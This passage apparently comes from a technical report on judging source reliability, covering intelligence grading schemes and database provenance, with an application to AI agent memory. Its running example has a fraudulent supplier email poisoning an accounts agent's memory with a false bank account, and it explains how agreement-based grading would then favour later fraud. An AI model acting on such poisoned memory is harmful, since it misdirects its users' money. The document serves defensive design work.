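Kelly and colleagues, three of whom worked on the first study, now attribute the finding to how that study scored errors. The old score tended to be lower when the two answers were near 0 or 100. People give extreme answers to A1 and E5, where both halves agree, so the old score favoured the matched grades. The new score is the larger of two measures of the gap between the answers, each adjusted for where the answers lie on the scale. It mildly penalises extreme answers.

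With this score, the advantage of matched grades disappeared. The analysts were most consistent on partly mismatched grades such as A3 and least consistent on fully matched ones. Members of the public also had the lowest error on partly mismatched grades, although only the difference from fully mismatched ones was statistically significant. On the 2023 data, the new score gave average errors of 0.20 for partly mismatched grades, 0.23 for fully mismatched ones and 0.30 for matched ones.

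The new score is also biased, in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that agreement between the grades makes people less consistent. A fairer test compares A5 and E1 with C3, a matched grade that people also place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had an error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference from E1 was significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, and the case against the Code doesn't depend on it.

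### Faults in the definitions

Irwin and Mandel make a more basic criticism in chapter 7 of SAS-114, a 2020 NATO research report on how intelligence services communicate uncertainty. They argue that some of the problems come from what the grades mean, and that officers could not remove these problems by grading more carefully.

The Code doesn't define what share of a source's reports must be right for it to be "usually reliable", or how much doubt counts as "minor". People interpret such vague terms differently. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which officers took "probable" to mean anything from a 10% to a 99% chance, and "improbable" anything from 0% to 70%, so one officer's "improbable" could mean a higher chance than another's "probable".

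Another fault is that the letter rates a source's past record, while the analyst needs to know whether to trust the source now. An informant who has long reported accurately on ship movements may have no access to cabinet meetings, or may have since acquired a reason to lie. Similarly, years of correct invoices don't show whether someone took over the supplier's mailbox last week. A patient adversary can also earn a good letter with true reports and then use it to get a false one believed.

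The number has a different problem because it largely measures agreement with what the analyst already believes. An older NATO standard assigned a 5 to reports that contradict earlier information or depart markedly from a target's established behaviour. A surprising but true report therefore scores worse than a deception that tells the analyst what they expect. Even the top grade depends on the confirming sources being independent, which is often hard to establish.

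Irwin and Mandel's main alternative is to state a numerical probability that the information is accurate. They also argued for this in a 2019 article. To support the estimate, they would give analysts a list of questions to consider, increase contact between collectors and analysts, and reassess the information whenever relevant new evidence arrives. Samet 1975 had similarly recommended a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all available information, including the source's measured record.

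As Icard objects, people disagree about numbers as well as words, but someone can later check a number. If only half of the reports an officer rates at 80% turn out to be true, the officer is overconfident and can adjust. Nobody can check "probably true" this way until people agree on what it means. The 2025 experiments give some further support, since judged accuracy was the only rating that in every case predicted people's willingness to use information.

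### A logic that starts with the content

Icard's own proposal keeps the letters and numbers but fixes the order in which officers apply them. An officer first grades the content against the available evidence, then adjusts that grade up or down according to the source's letter. This order is meant to give content priority, as Samet's captains did.

The first step uses a plausibility model, a set of possible situations ranked by how plausible the officer finds them. Icard's example is a message that a hostile country is building eight nuclear submarines. Two pieces of evidence are that the country has received eight submarine hulls and that it has decided to buy new reactors. Each possible situation is one combination of true or false for the message and each piece of evidence. Among situations in which at least one piece of evidence is true, the most plausible have degree 1, the next most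 plausible have degree 2, and so on to 5. Situations in which none of the evidence is true have degree 6, because there is then nothing to judge the message by.

In the example, the message gets a 1 if both pieces of evidence are true and a 2 if only the hulls have arrived. If only the reactor purchase is true, the officer rates both the message and its denial level 3.

The second step applies the letter. If d is the degree of a situation in which the message is true, then:

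new degree = Cut(d − k), where k is 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C, 0 for F, −1 for D and −2 for E.

Cut keeps the result between 1 and 5. Situations in which the message is false move by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the content was a 6, there is no starting grade to adjust, so the result depends only on the source. Applied to the other five content grades, the rule gives these results:

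| Source | Content 1 | Content 2 | Content 3 | Content 4 | Content 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The F row is the most attractive part because a source that "cannot be judged" neither raises nor lowers a report's content grade. The supplier's email, graded F5, stays at 5.

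The rest of the table fits the stated aim less well. The calculation starts with the content grade, but the source grade can outweigh it. With an A source, four of the five content grades become 1, and even an improbable report (A5) becomes 2, "probably true". That ranks it above E1, which becomes 3, although the analysts in the 2025 study rated E1 as more accurate. This rule would be dangerous for an agent, because someone who took over one A-rated account could get almost any claim accepted, including a false account number that contradicted the agent's records.

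Another problem is that the bottom rows count a bad source's word as evidence that its claim is false. That makes sense if the source usually lies, but not if it guesses, because a guess isn't evidence either way. A confirmed report also rests on evidence from other sources, so it's hard to see why an unreliable source repeating it should lower its rating to "possibly true". An adversary could use this to cast doubt on a true claim by having a discredited source report it.

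The letters can't separate liars from guessers because they combine honesty with competence. Icard's second scheme separates them by classing the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false, which makes nine types of message. If a clerk at the supplier mistypes a digit, the message is misinformation, meaning false content from an honest source. The fraudster's email is a lie. The agent would lose the money either way, but only the lie is a reason to distrust the sender's other messages. To use this scheme, though, an officer would have to know whether the content was true and the source honest, which the grading was supposed to help establish.

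Subjective logic, an older approach that Icard reviews, handles ignorance better by representing an opinion as separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A source with a mixed record has similar amounts of belief and disbelief, while a new source has mostly uncertainty. A single midpoint grade would make the two look identical. Icard objects that the amounts are still subjective and that the method lets a report's content change the source's grade, which is the reverse of how officers think. The second objection matters less for software, which doesn't need to copy officers' habits.

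### Which faults would a program inherit?

Some of the failures in these experiments come from human judgement. A fixed rule gives the same inputs the same grade every time and isn't affected by the career incentives that can lead officers to prefer B2. Software can also keep the two grades independent, which officers found difficult, by having one component grade the sender without seeing the claim and another compare the claim with the evidence without seeing who sent it.

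Much of this advantage disappears if a language model does the grading from a prompt that contains everything at once. The guard model that Sunil and colleagues tested gave a perfect score to every note it stored, whether poisoned or harmless, so its scores were even more clustered than those in the Army exercise. The developer would also have to decide what percentage "usually reliable" means.

Automation doesn't fix the faults in the definitions. A program that computes a sender's reliability from past messages still can't tell whether the sender's motives have changed or someone else is using the account. It also has to store a value for unknown senders. If a developer enters 0.5 because the database requires a number, a stranger will outrank a known supplier with a poor record. A separate "unknown" value avoids this if the code that later reads the grade also handles it separately.

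Grading by agreement may be more dangerous in an agent than in an intelligence service, because the agent checks new information against its own notes. After the April payment, the store contains two notes that mention the fraudster's account. A second fraudulent email in May would agree with both and get a 2. If the real supplier then wrote to ask why its invoice was unpaid and gave its true account number, that email would contradict the notes and get a 5.

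Even a perfect grading rule can't be applied to a message whose source is unknown. An intelligence officer usually knows which informant supplied a report, even when the informant's name is secret. But when an agent condenses an email into one line about a bank account, it may keep neither the sender's address nor the result of any check on that address.

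## What does database provenance record, and how can trust be computed from it?

If the agent had kept the sender's address and the result of any check on it, it would have the start of a provenance record. Such a record shows where an item came from and how the system produced it. Database researchers have studied these records since about 1990. According to *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), people used to trust a database because a few knowledgeable people controlled its contents. Once anyone could copy and combine data on the web, users needed another reason to believe a result.

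A database keeps data in tables, and a query is a short program that selects and combines rows to produce a result. The result, like a note in an agent's memory, derives from other stored information. But a query follows exact rules, unlike a language model writing a summary, so researchers can work out which inputs contributed to the result and how.

### Why, where and how

Cheney and colleagues use the example of a travel website. These are some of its rows:

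| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, phone 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |

Suppose a customer asks for the phone number of every agency that runs boat tours, and one line of the answer is "BayTours, 415-1200". *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) separates two questions about such a line: which source data influenced its inclusion, and which location its contents came from.

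Why-provenance lists each set of rows that is enough to justify the line. Here the sets are {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}, because the query needs the agency's own row and at least one of its boat tours. If BayTours cancelled its Monterey tour, the line would stay. A flat list of contributing rows (t1, t5, t6) would not show that either boat tour is enough.

Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. The number 415-1200 came from the phone cell of t1, not from any tour row. Where-provenance is often more useful for a supplier's bank account, since a dozen documents may mention the supplier while only one contains the account number.

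Where-provenance depends on how a programmer phrases the query. The name "HarborCruz" appears in both t2 and t7, so two queries that always return the same answers can copy it from different rows and give it different origins. DBNotes, a system that carries users' annotations from a source cell to its copies, has a mode that avoids this problem by gathering the annotations that any equivalent query would carry over.

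How-provenance also records how the query combined the inputs. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial. Multiplication means the query used two rows together, and addition means either of two routes is enough to produce the result. The BayTours line becomes t1·t5 + t1·t6.

In an example from the same paper, two results both draw on rows r and s, so a flat list of inputs is the same for each. Their polynomials are 2s² + r·s and 2r² + r·s. This difference matters for trust because, if r turns out to be unreliable, the first result can still be derived from s alone, while every term of the second contains r. Listing the sets of rows sufficient for each result would also show this difference, but the polynomial adds how many ways there are to derive the result and how often each one uses a row.

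### Calculating with the record

Suppose the accounts firm's database contains the statement that a supplier's account ends in 4471. There are two ways to derive it. Row x, in the firm's own register, gives the supplier's reference number, and row y, in a list from a trade partner, gives the bank account for that reference number. Row z comes from an old spreadsheet that states the supplier's account directly. The statement needs x and y together, or z alone, so its provenance is

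x·y + z.

Suppose the firm's trust in the three rows is 0.9 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.3 for z. One way to combine these numbers is to give each route the trust of its least trusted input, then give the result the trust of its most trusted route. The route through x and y gets 0.4 and the route through z gets 0.3, so the result gets 0.4.

Another way is to treat each number as the probability that its row is correct. If the rows are independent, x and y are both correct with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Both routes fail with probability (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.448, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.448 = 0.552.

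This calculation multiplies probabilities twice, each time assuming that the errors are independent. That assumption would be false if, for example, the trade partner had copied its list from the old spreadsheet. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the same three numbers allow any probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

The figure of 0.4 can be calculated without that assumption, but it is a coarse ranking rather than a probability. Adding a second, independent route with a value of 0.4 would leave the result at 0.4, and a chain of fifty steps each rated 0.9 would still score 0.9.

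If the firm loses confidence in x altogether, it can set x to zero. The expression becomes 0·y + z, which is z. The statement still has support, with a trust of 0.3 under either method, and the firm can work this out without rerunning the query. If it set both x and z to zero, the statement would have no support.

The algebra behind these calculations is a commutative semiring. This is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the familiar rules: the order and grouping of terms don't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division aren't required. Green and colleagues proved that, for queries built from the basic operations of selecting, joining and merging rows, a database can compute the polynomial first and substitute values later. The result is the same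 as if it had carried those values through the whole query. One stored record therefore supports several calculations:

| What the values stand for | "·" becomes | "+" becomes | x·y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each row is still accepted | and | or | accepted, with or without x |
| Number of copies of each row | multiply | add | 2, if there is one copy of each |
| Trust, by weakest input and best route | take the smaller | take the larger | 0.4 |
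| The event that each row is correct | both occur | at least one occurs | an event of probability 0.552, if the rows are independent |

The last line uses events instead of their probabilities because probabilities don't form a semiring under the rule for combining two independent alternatives, p + q − pq. Multiplication doesn't distribute over that rule, so a program has to build the whole expression first and compute the probability at the end.

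Green and colleagues also extended the method to data that helps to derive itself. The agent's memory contains such a loop after the April payment. The note of the new account is based on the supplier email, the payment record is based on the note, and the payment record then seems to support the note. If e is the email, n the note, p the payment record and w the log entry showing that the agent paid, the equations are n = e + p and p = n·w. A program solves them by setting n and p to zero and substituting repeatedly until nothing changes. Under the rule of weakest input and best route, n settles at the value of e, and p can't exceed it. The payment therefore adds no trust to the note, and if e falls to zero, so do both records. This holds only if the system recorded that the payment relied on the note. Otherwise, the payment looks like a separate source.

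### Databases that used provenance to decide trust

In *Trio*, Widom (2005) proposed a database at Stanford that would store each item with its accuracy and lineage. In one motivating case, a sensor in a network proves faulty, someone lowers the confidence of its recent readings, and the system then lowers the confidence of every summary computed from them. Another case was an annual bird count, in which professional ornithologists supply better sightings than hobbyists and the data may need correcting years later. Users could ask for all records derived solely from high-confidence data. Trio's first working version, which Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues describe in *Trio-One*, ran on top of a conventional database.

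Cheney and colleagues use Trio to show how easily a program can miscalculate a derived confidence. An agency's row has a confidence of 0.7, and two of its tours to Santa Cruz have confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. The query returns where customers can travel and which number to call. The Santa Cruz result requires the agency's row and at least one of the tours. The chance that at least one tour exists is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the result's confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

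If a program instead calculates the confidence at every step, it may first join the agency to each tour, giving 0.42 and 0.35, and then combine these as if they were independent. The result, 0.623, is too high because both routes depend on the same agency row, which the program has counted twice. Trio avoids this error by keeping the full expression and calculating the confidence from it.

Trio's method needs the starting values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 as inputs, and it assumes that the original rows are independent.

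ORCHESTRA, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, applied provenance to biologists' databases, which cover overlapping material and often contradict each other. No central authority decides which database is right, so each participant keeps its own copy and sets trust conditions that specify which data and sources it considers authoritative (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2007, *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance*). Data moves between participants through mappings, which are rules that translate rows from one database's layout to another's. For each row, the system records the mapping that produced it and the rows it came from.

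*Provenance in ORCHESTRA* (2010), a later account by Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, gives examples of the policies this allows. A database called BioSQL could reject any record about the housefly that came from a database called GUS, accept anything from a third called uBio, or reject everything that a particular mapping produced. BioSQL would still accept a row from a distrusted mapping if trusted mappings also produced that row from trusted rows, because the "+" in the polynomial represents alternative ways to derive a row.

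Being able to distrust a mapping would be useful for agents too. In an agent, the closest thing to a mapping is the step that condenses an email into a note, and a firm might reasonably trust the email but distrust the note.

ORCHESTRA also supports graded trust. When two records conflict, for instance by giving different values where the database allows only one, it keeps the record with the higher score and discards the other. If the old account number is on file and a new one arrives in an unverified email, this rule would keep the old number. That would stop the fraud but also a genuine change, and once the system discards the new number, nobody is prompted to phone the supplier.

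Trio and ORCHESTRA both save provenance when they derive data, which Cheney and colleagues call the eager approach. In the lazy approach, a program reconstructs provenance on demand by working backwards from the result, using the source data and the query. This needs no extra storage and works with existing systems, but it fails if the source data is gone. It suits agents poorly because an agent may no longer have the source email when someone asks about it, and a program can't reverse the steps of a language model's summary as it can those of a query.

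### Scoring data and suppliers together

None of these systems determines how much to trust an original source. The *Use Case Simple Trustworthiness Assessment* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, describes the usual practice as very simple: software finds a trust score for the source and gives that score to whatever the source supplied.

In *Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2008) proposed computing trust scores for reports and their suppliers together. They considered a report probably true if trustworthy suppliers provide it, and a supplier trustworthy if most of its reports are true. Because each score depends on the other, the program starts from what users already know about the suppliers, scores the reports, sets each supplier's score to the average of its reports' scores, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

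Four things affect a report's trust score. Similar reports raise it, but by less if they reached the user by similar paths. Conflicting reports lower it. If an intermediary inferred the report from other data, the score also depends on the intermediary and on those inputs. In one example, reports place a man called Chris in West Lafayette and in Chicago at the same hour, so at least one is wrong. A further report that he was at Purdue University supports West Lafayette, because the university is there. Two reports that started at different airports but passed through the same two police stations share two of three stops, so their path similarity is 0.67.

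For a group of similar reports, the formula is

new score = 1 − the product, over all reports in the group, of (1 − old score × s), where s = e^(−d/(N·w)).

Here d is the largest difference between any two reports in the group, N is the number of reports, and w is an average that shrinks as the reports' paths become more alike. A small w is supposed to make s small and so weaken the support.

The formula fails where it's needed most, on exact copies, because d is then 0 and s is 1 whatever the paths were. Suppose a fraudster whose messages start with a score of 0.3 sends the same message five times from the same address. After one pass, each message has a score of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and further passes raise it. The printed formula for conflict is also faulty, because it adds a positive quantity. This would raise the score of a disputed report, but according to the text, conflict should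 lower it.

Even with correct formulas, each score would still depend on the other. The Admiralty Code forbids this by having officers judge the source and the content separately.

Dai and colleagues tested only the speed of their method, using artificial data because they lacked suitable real datasets. The method prepared 50,000 reports in under two minutes and computed their scores in less than a second. They left for later work the question of whether the scores identify true reports.

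### A common vocabulary, and its extension to AI agents

Databases, scientific software and AI agents describe provenance in different ways, which makes it hard to follow an item from one system to another. In 2013, W3C published a shared vocabulary called PROV, which has three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person, organisation or software responsible for the activity.

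In the supplier case, the email and the note are entities. Writing the note is an activity that used the email and generated the note. PROV associates that activity with the accounts agent and attributes the note to that agent. The email also has an author, and the record would have to show that the firm doesn't know who it was.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this vocabulary to language-model agents. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call as an activity. The record links each model call to its prompt, its response, and details of the model such as its name, provider and settings. Once a developer has added a marker to each tool's code and wrapped the model in a recording layer, the software captures these links as the agent runs.

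Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts layer by layer. A simulation scores the possible settings for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into later ones, so one mistake could spoil many layers. With the combined record, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and data behind it, or find everything a bad decision affected. They demonstrated such searches but didn't measure how often they find the cause of an error, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished.

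*Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) notes that records like PROV-AGENT's focus on the model's calls and the agent's actions, and leave out what the user was doing and what the user thought of the answer. For a memory item, such a record would omit the most useful fact, which is whether the bookkeeper ever confirmed the account number.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between influencing a result and being evidence for it, which PROV's basic links don't do. For example, a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The survey therefore adds relations for support and contradiction to the ones that record what the agent did. The added relations are harder to fill in because software can observe that a model call used an email, but someone or something has to judge whether the email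 is a good reason to believe the note.

Provenance links can also help an agent find what it needs, which may give developers a reason to store them even if security isn't their main concern. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026), Wang, Ju and colleagues used 2,000 questions about past agent sessions to measure how often a system retrieved all the evidence for an answer within 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Splitting the history where tool inputs and outputs begin and end, instead of into fixed blocks of 512 tokens, raised this rate by 19 percentage points. Following the links between steps added another 4.6 points, mostly for questions whose evidence spanned several steps.

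To connect an earlier output to a later tool call, their program looks for an exact match of a web address, file path, file name or similar identifier. This is close to where-provenance and has the same narrow scope. A match shows that a string reappeared, but not that one step caused another.

### Making changes to the record visible

Trust computed from provenance is unreliable if an attacker can edit the provenance. In 2009, Xu, Ni and colleagues observed in *A Characterization of The Problem of Secure Provenance Management* that research had dealt almost entirely with collecting, storing and searching provenance, and had neglected its security. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that few AI agent systems reported any protection that would expose tampering.

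The usual protections rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of an account number produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two texts with the same fingerprint. RAND's guide *Data Provenance* lists hashes as a way to check that data is unchanged and digital signatures as a way to check who it came from.

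To sign a record, its author combines the record's hash with a private key that only the author holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this text, and the check fails if someone has altered the record since.

Signatures on separate records don't reveal that someone has deleted a record or changed the order. A hash chain deals with this by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

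hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after n records. If an attacker changes or removes the third record, the third fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the entire log could recalculate every fingerprint from that point on. The protection therefore depends on someone else holding a recent fingerprint to compare against.

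Checking one entry in a long chain can require recalculating many hashes. A Merkle log makes this faster by arranging the hashes in a tree. It hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that a record is included, the log's operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a million records. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, so an outside auditor who keeps only the roots can detect a rewritten history.

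These methods make a record tamper-evident, so they expose changes but don't prevent them. They also cover only what someone entered, so if the agent never logged the email, the chain has no gap that would reveal the omission. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) notes that across organisations, one party can change its own data and leave the other with outdated provenance.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved those exact words. Dai and colleagues point out that this does not protect against a party that supplies false data on purpose or cannot supply good data. If the fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the supplier's mail server will sign the fraudulent email like any other message. The agent can then sign its note and add it to a Merkle log. An auditor who checks the log in May will find that the account number is the fraudster's even though every signature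 and hash is correct.

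## Where do provenance records fail?

Many provenance records have gaps, usually because data passed through a step that doesn't record its inputs. Buneman, Chapman and Cheney (2006), in *Provenance Management in Curated Databases*, describe a molecular biologist who keeps a small database of proteins. She copies entries from the web pages of larger databases, relabels some fields and corrects a publication number. A year later she notices a discrepancy, but she can't remember where the odd data came from. The larger databases have changed, so the same searches return different results, and she may have to throw the data away.

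Even if each database keeps perfect records of its own contents, those records can miss the copying and pasting between databases. Buneman and colleagues built an editor that records each insertion, deletion and paste, but it works only if people make every change through it.

When copied information carries no record of its source, errors can remain in the copies after the original is corrected. Curators and software at UniProtKB, a large public protein database, often copy sentences from one entry to another without recording the source. In a 2012 release, the automatically annotated part held about 26.7 million sentences, only 8,131 of them distinct. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, compared successive releases to infer where sentences had started. Some sentences remained in other entries after curators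 had removed them from the original ones, and some of these appeared to be wrong. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, note that correcting such an error may mean changing many records, often across several databases.

The accounts agent can just as easily lose track of where information came from. If a search tool returns a short answer without links, the agent can record the tool but not the web page. Or the bookkeeper might paste a paragraph from the fraudster's email into the chat, and the agent's record would attribute the fraudster's words to the bookkeeper.

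### Which inputs mattered?

Even a record that lists every input to a step may not show which of them affected the output. Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012), in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, explain that records of scientific workflows typically treat each step as a black box and assume that every output depends on every input, although an output often depends on only a few. Some organisations prefer this less precise record. *Labeling Workflow Views with Fine-Grained Dependencies* (2012) describes security views that show every output as depending on every input, to hide how a step works.

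The alternative is to guess which inputs mattered. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) points out that a missing link can hide an important flow of information, and an incorrect link can implicate a harmless program.

Assuming that every earlier input affected an output leads to dependency explosion, a problem security researchers know from tracing attacks on computers. An operating system can log which files and network connections each program read or wrote, but it can't log what happened inside the program. If a browser has been open all day, any file it saves might depend on any page it loaded earlier.

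In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an attack to test provenance records. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and read 14 emails, one of which contained a malicious link. When the user clicked it, Firefox downloaded a program that gave an attacker hidden access. The standard log traced the program back to Firefox but did not identify which of Firefox's 225 network connections was responsible. It also linked the email program to every email the user had opened.

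Timing didn't help, because the connection closest in time to the download was to Google. An earlier technique that split each program's activity at every network read reduced the graph from 354 links to 145, but it also lost the path to the malicious email.

Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, relies on the fact that long-running programs usually repeat a loop that handles one event at a time, such as one request or one click. All 94 programs the researchers examined worked this way. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit, so an output depends only on the inputs of its own unit and of any units that passed data to that unit through the computer's memory. BEEP finds the loops and these transfers by observing the program on a few typical tasks, then adds logging at the relevant points.

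| Investigation | Links in the standard log's graph | Links with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the downloaded program to its source | 354 | 23 |
| Find everything an intruder affected | 2,135 | 4 |
| Find which secret file leaked, and to whom | 51 | 6 |
| Trace a file's history (average of 100 random files) | 786 | 67 |

In the leak investigation, the standard log left three possible files and 38 possible destinations, while BEEP identified one of each. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and added about 12% to the log. But it will probably miss a handover that never occurred during the training tasks.

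Among later systems, *MPI* avoids training by marking a program's high-level tasks in its code, and *HADES* (2024) splits activity by login session, which also helps when an attack crosses several machines. But according to *After the Breach* (2024), many traditional partitioning systems need user interaction, changes to the core of the operating system or one particular operating system. Dependency explosion therefore remains a practical problem. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted graphs of about 10 to 100 links, whereas real ones can exceed a million.

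An agent's context window creates the same problem. Suppose the accounts agent reads forty emails in a session and writes twelve notes. A record that links every note to every email has 480 links, and one hostile email makes all twelve notes suspect. A developer could instead have the model process each email in a separate call that contains only that email and the standing instructions, so that each note depends on nothing else. But the model could then no longer notice when one email contradicts another.

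Memory can undo this separation. In the intruder case, most of the 2,135 links arose because the intruder had edited the file of past commands, which every new terminal session reads when it starts. Similarly, an agent such as HERMES loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so one bad item becomes a possible cause of everything the agent does afterward.

### Why a paraphrase has no exact lineage

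Amsterdamer and colleagues solved the black-box problem for some workflows by describing each step in Pig Latin, a data-processing language whose operations have defined effects. Software could then work out which inputs each output depended on.

Nobody can yet trace each sentence of a language model's summary to the input sentences it came from, because the model computes each word from the whole context. Software can log that an email was in the context when the model wrote a note, but a person or program has to estimate whether the note depended on that email.

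Wang and colleagues want each provenance link labeled to show whether it was instrumented, inferred or declared. The agent's software records instrumented links as events happen. Inferred links are judgments that a person or a model makes afterwards. Declared links are the agent's own reports, such as a citation in its answer. They deserve the least weight because a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

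One way to test a link between an email and a note is to remove the email, run the model again and see whether the note changes. Testing forty emails takes at least forty more runs, and more if the model's wording varies between runs. The test also fails when two emails contain the same account number, because removing either one leaves the note unchanged, which suggests that neither mattered. Why-provenance for a database query would instead list each as sufficient.

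It is hard to measure how good an agent's provenance records are. Wang and colleagues observe that one session can have several defensible dependency graphs, because people disagree about whether an available but unnecessary passage counts as a dependency. Scoring a system against a single answer key would therefore partly measure how well the people who made the key agree with each other. Some designs, such as MemLineage, allow for this uncertainty by giving each link an estimated weight.

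### One label for many statements

A provenance record can name the right source and still be too coarse. *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases* describes databases that give references for a whole entry, which makes it hard to find the support for any particular statement.

An agent that labels whole documents has the same difficulty. A genuine email from the supplier may quote a message from a stranger, and a company's web page may carry comments from visitors. The agent might also save a single session summary containing both the bookkeeper's instructions and the account number from the email. Labeling that summary as trusted would also mark the fraudster's number as trusted, while labeling it as untrusted would give the agent reason to doubt the bookkeeper's actual instructions.

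Finer labels take more time and space. When Buneman and colleagues recorded every change separately, each database update took up to 28% longer. They then recorded only the net result of each group of changes and let the parts of a copied entry inherit the whole entry's link. Together, these measures typically cut the extra time to less than 5–10% and the storage by a factor of five to seven.

Inheritance would help an agent less, because it relies on every part of an exact copy having the same source. A summary that merges five emails has no single source link that all its sentences can inherit. Recording only net results would also discard intermediate drafts, and the model may have dropped the words "according to an unverified email" in one of them.

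### Forged and missing histories

Attackers can also tamper with provenance records. *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) describes a way to protect documents that pass between people who each control their own computer. Whoever changes a document adds a signed record to its hash chain. In the paper's example, a doctor misreads a patient's test results and later wants to alter the diagnosis on file, but the next audit would expose the change.

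The scheme stops one person from secretly removing or inserting other people's records at the start or in the middle of the history. It also stops two conspirators from inserting a record in somebody else's name. It slowed the system by 1% to 13% for typical workloads.

The end of the history is easier to tamper with, because whoever holds the latest version can remove the last record, undo the change it describes and continue from there. The scheme also does not cover someone who deletes the entire history, or who memorises the contents and retypes them.

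For many uses this is acceptable. In *Secure provenance*, Hasan, Sion and Winslett give the example of a pharmacy that refuses any shipment without a history showing that it passed through approved middlemen. A criminal gains nothing by deleting the history of genuine drugs, because that makes them worthless.

Agent memory usually provides no incentive to preserve a note's history. When most notes have no recorded history, an attacker can delete a damaging one without making the note look unusual or lose its influence. A developer could make the agent distrust every note without a history, but the agent would then also distrust everything it saved before record-keeping began.

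Retyping is an even bigger difference. For Hasan and colleagues, a spy who memorises a document and retypes it is an unusual case, but an agent does something similar whenever it reads an email and writes a note in its own words. This can make the email's claim look like the agent's own, even if no one tampers with the log.

To cover this, an agent's records would have to include what it read as well as what it wrote. Hasan and colleagues originally considered tracking reads impractical and insecure, because people can read through channels that nobody monitors. *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009) later reported a slowdown of 12% to 16% when the system tracked both reads and changes. An agent's reads may be easier to track than a person's, because the surrounding software supplies everything in the model's context.

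The signatures offer less protection in an agent, though. Hasan and colleagues' guarantees depend on different people holding different keys, but a single program may write and sign all of an agent's records. An attacker who controls that program can fabricate and sign the whole history.

### Accurate histories of false claims

The doctor's original diagnosis was wrong, even though the record of it was authentic. Provenance could show who made the mistake, but only after the patient had become ill and somebody had reason to check.

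If a clerk at the real supplier mistypes a digit, the accounts agent could also store the wrong account number with an accurate provenance record. The record would correctly show that the email came from the supplier, the agent copied the number exactly, and nobody altered the note.

### What current memory systems keep

Wang and colleagues also say a memory system should record the source, time, writer, supporting evidence and confidence level of each new note. For an update, it should record the previous version, the reason for the change and any conflict. For a retrieval, it should record the query and what then used the note. For the supplier note, these fields would show the March email, the lack of confirmation, the old account number and the April payment.

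The survey rates seven memory systems and three security tools that monitor a running agent from outside: Fides, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry. "Full" means the system has an explicit, documented mechanism. "Partial" means the mechanism works indirectly or only for some kinds of memory, and "data only" means the system exposes the necessary information but doesn't use it.

| System | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Outdated items | Checking against evidence |
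|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | partial | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Reflexion | partial | partial | absent | absent | partial |
| MemoryBank | partial | full | data only | data only | absent |
| MemGPT | full | full | data only | data only | absent |
| LongMem | partial | full | absent | partial | absent |
| Mem0 | full | full | data only | partial | partial |
| A-MEM | full | full | data only | partial | absent |
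| Fides and NeuroTaint | full | full | full | partial | full |
| Agent-Sentry | full | full | partial | partial | full |

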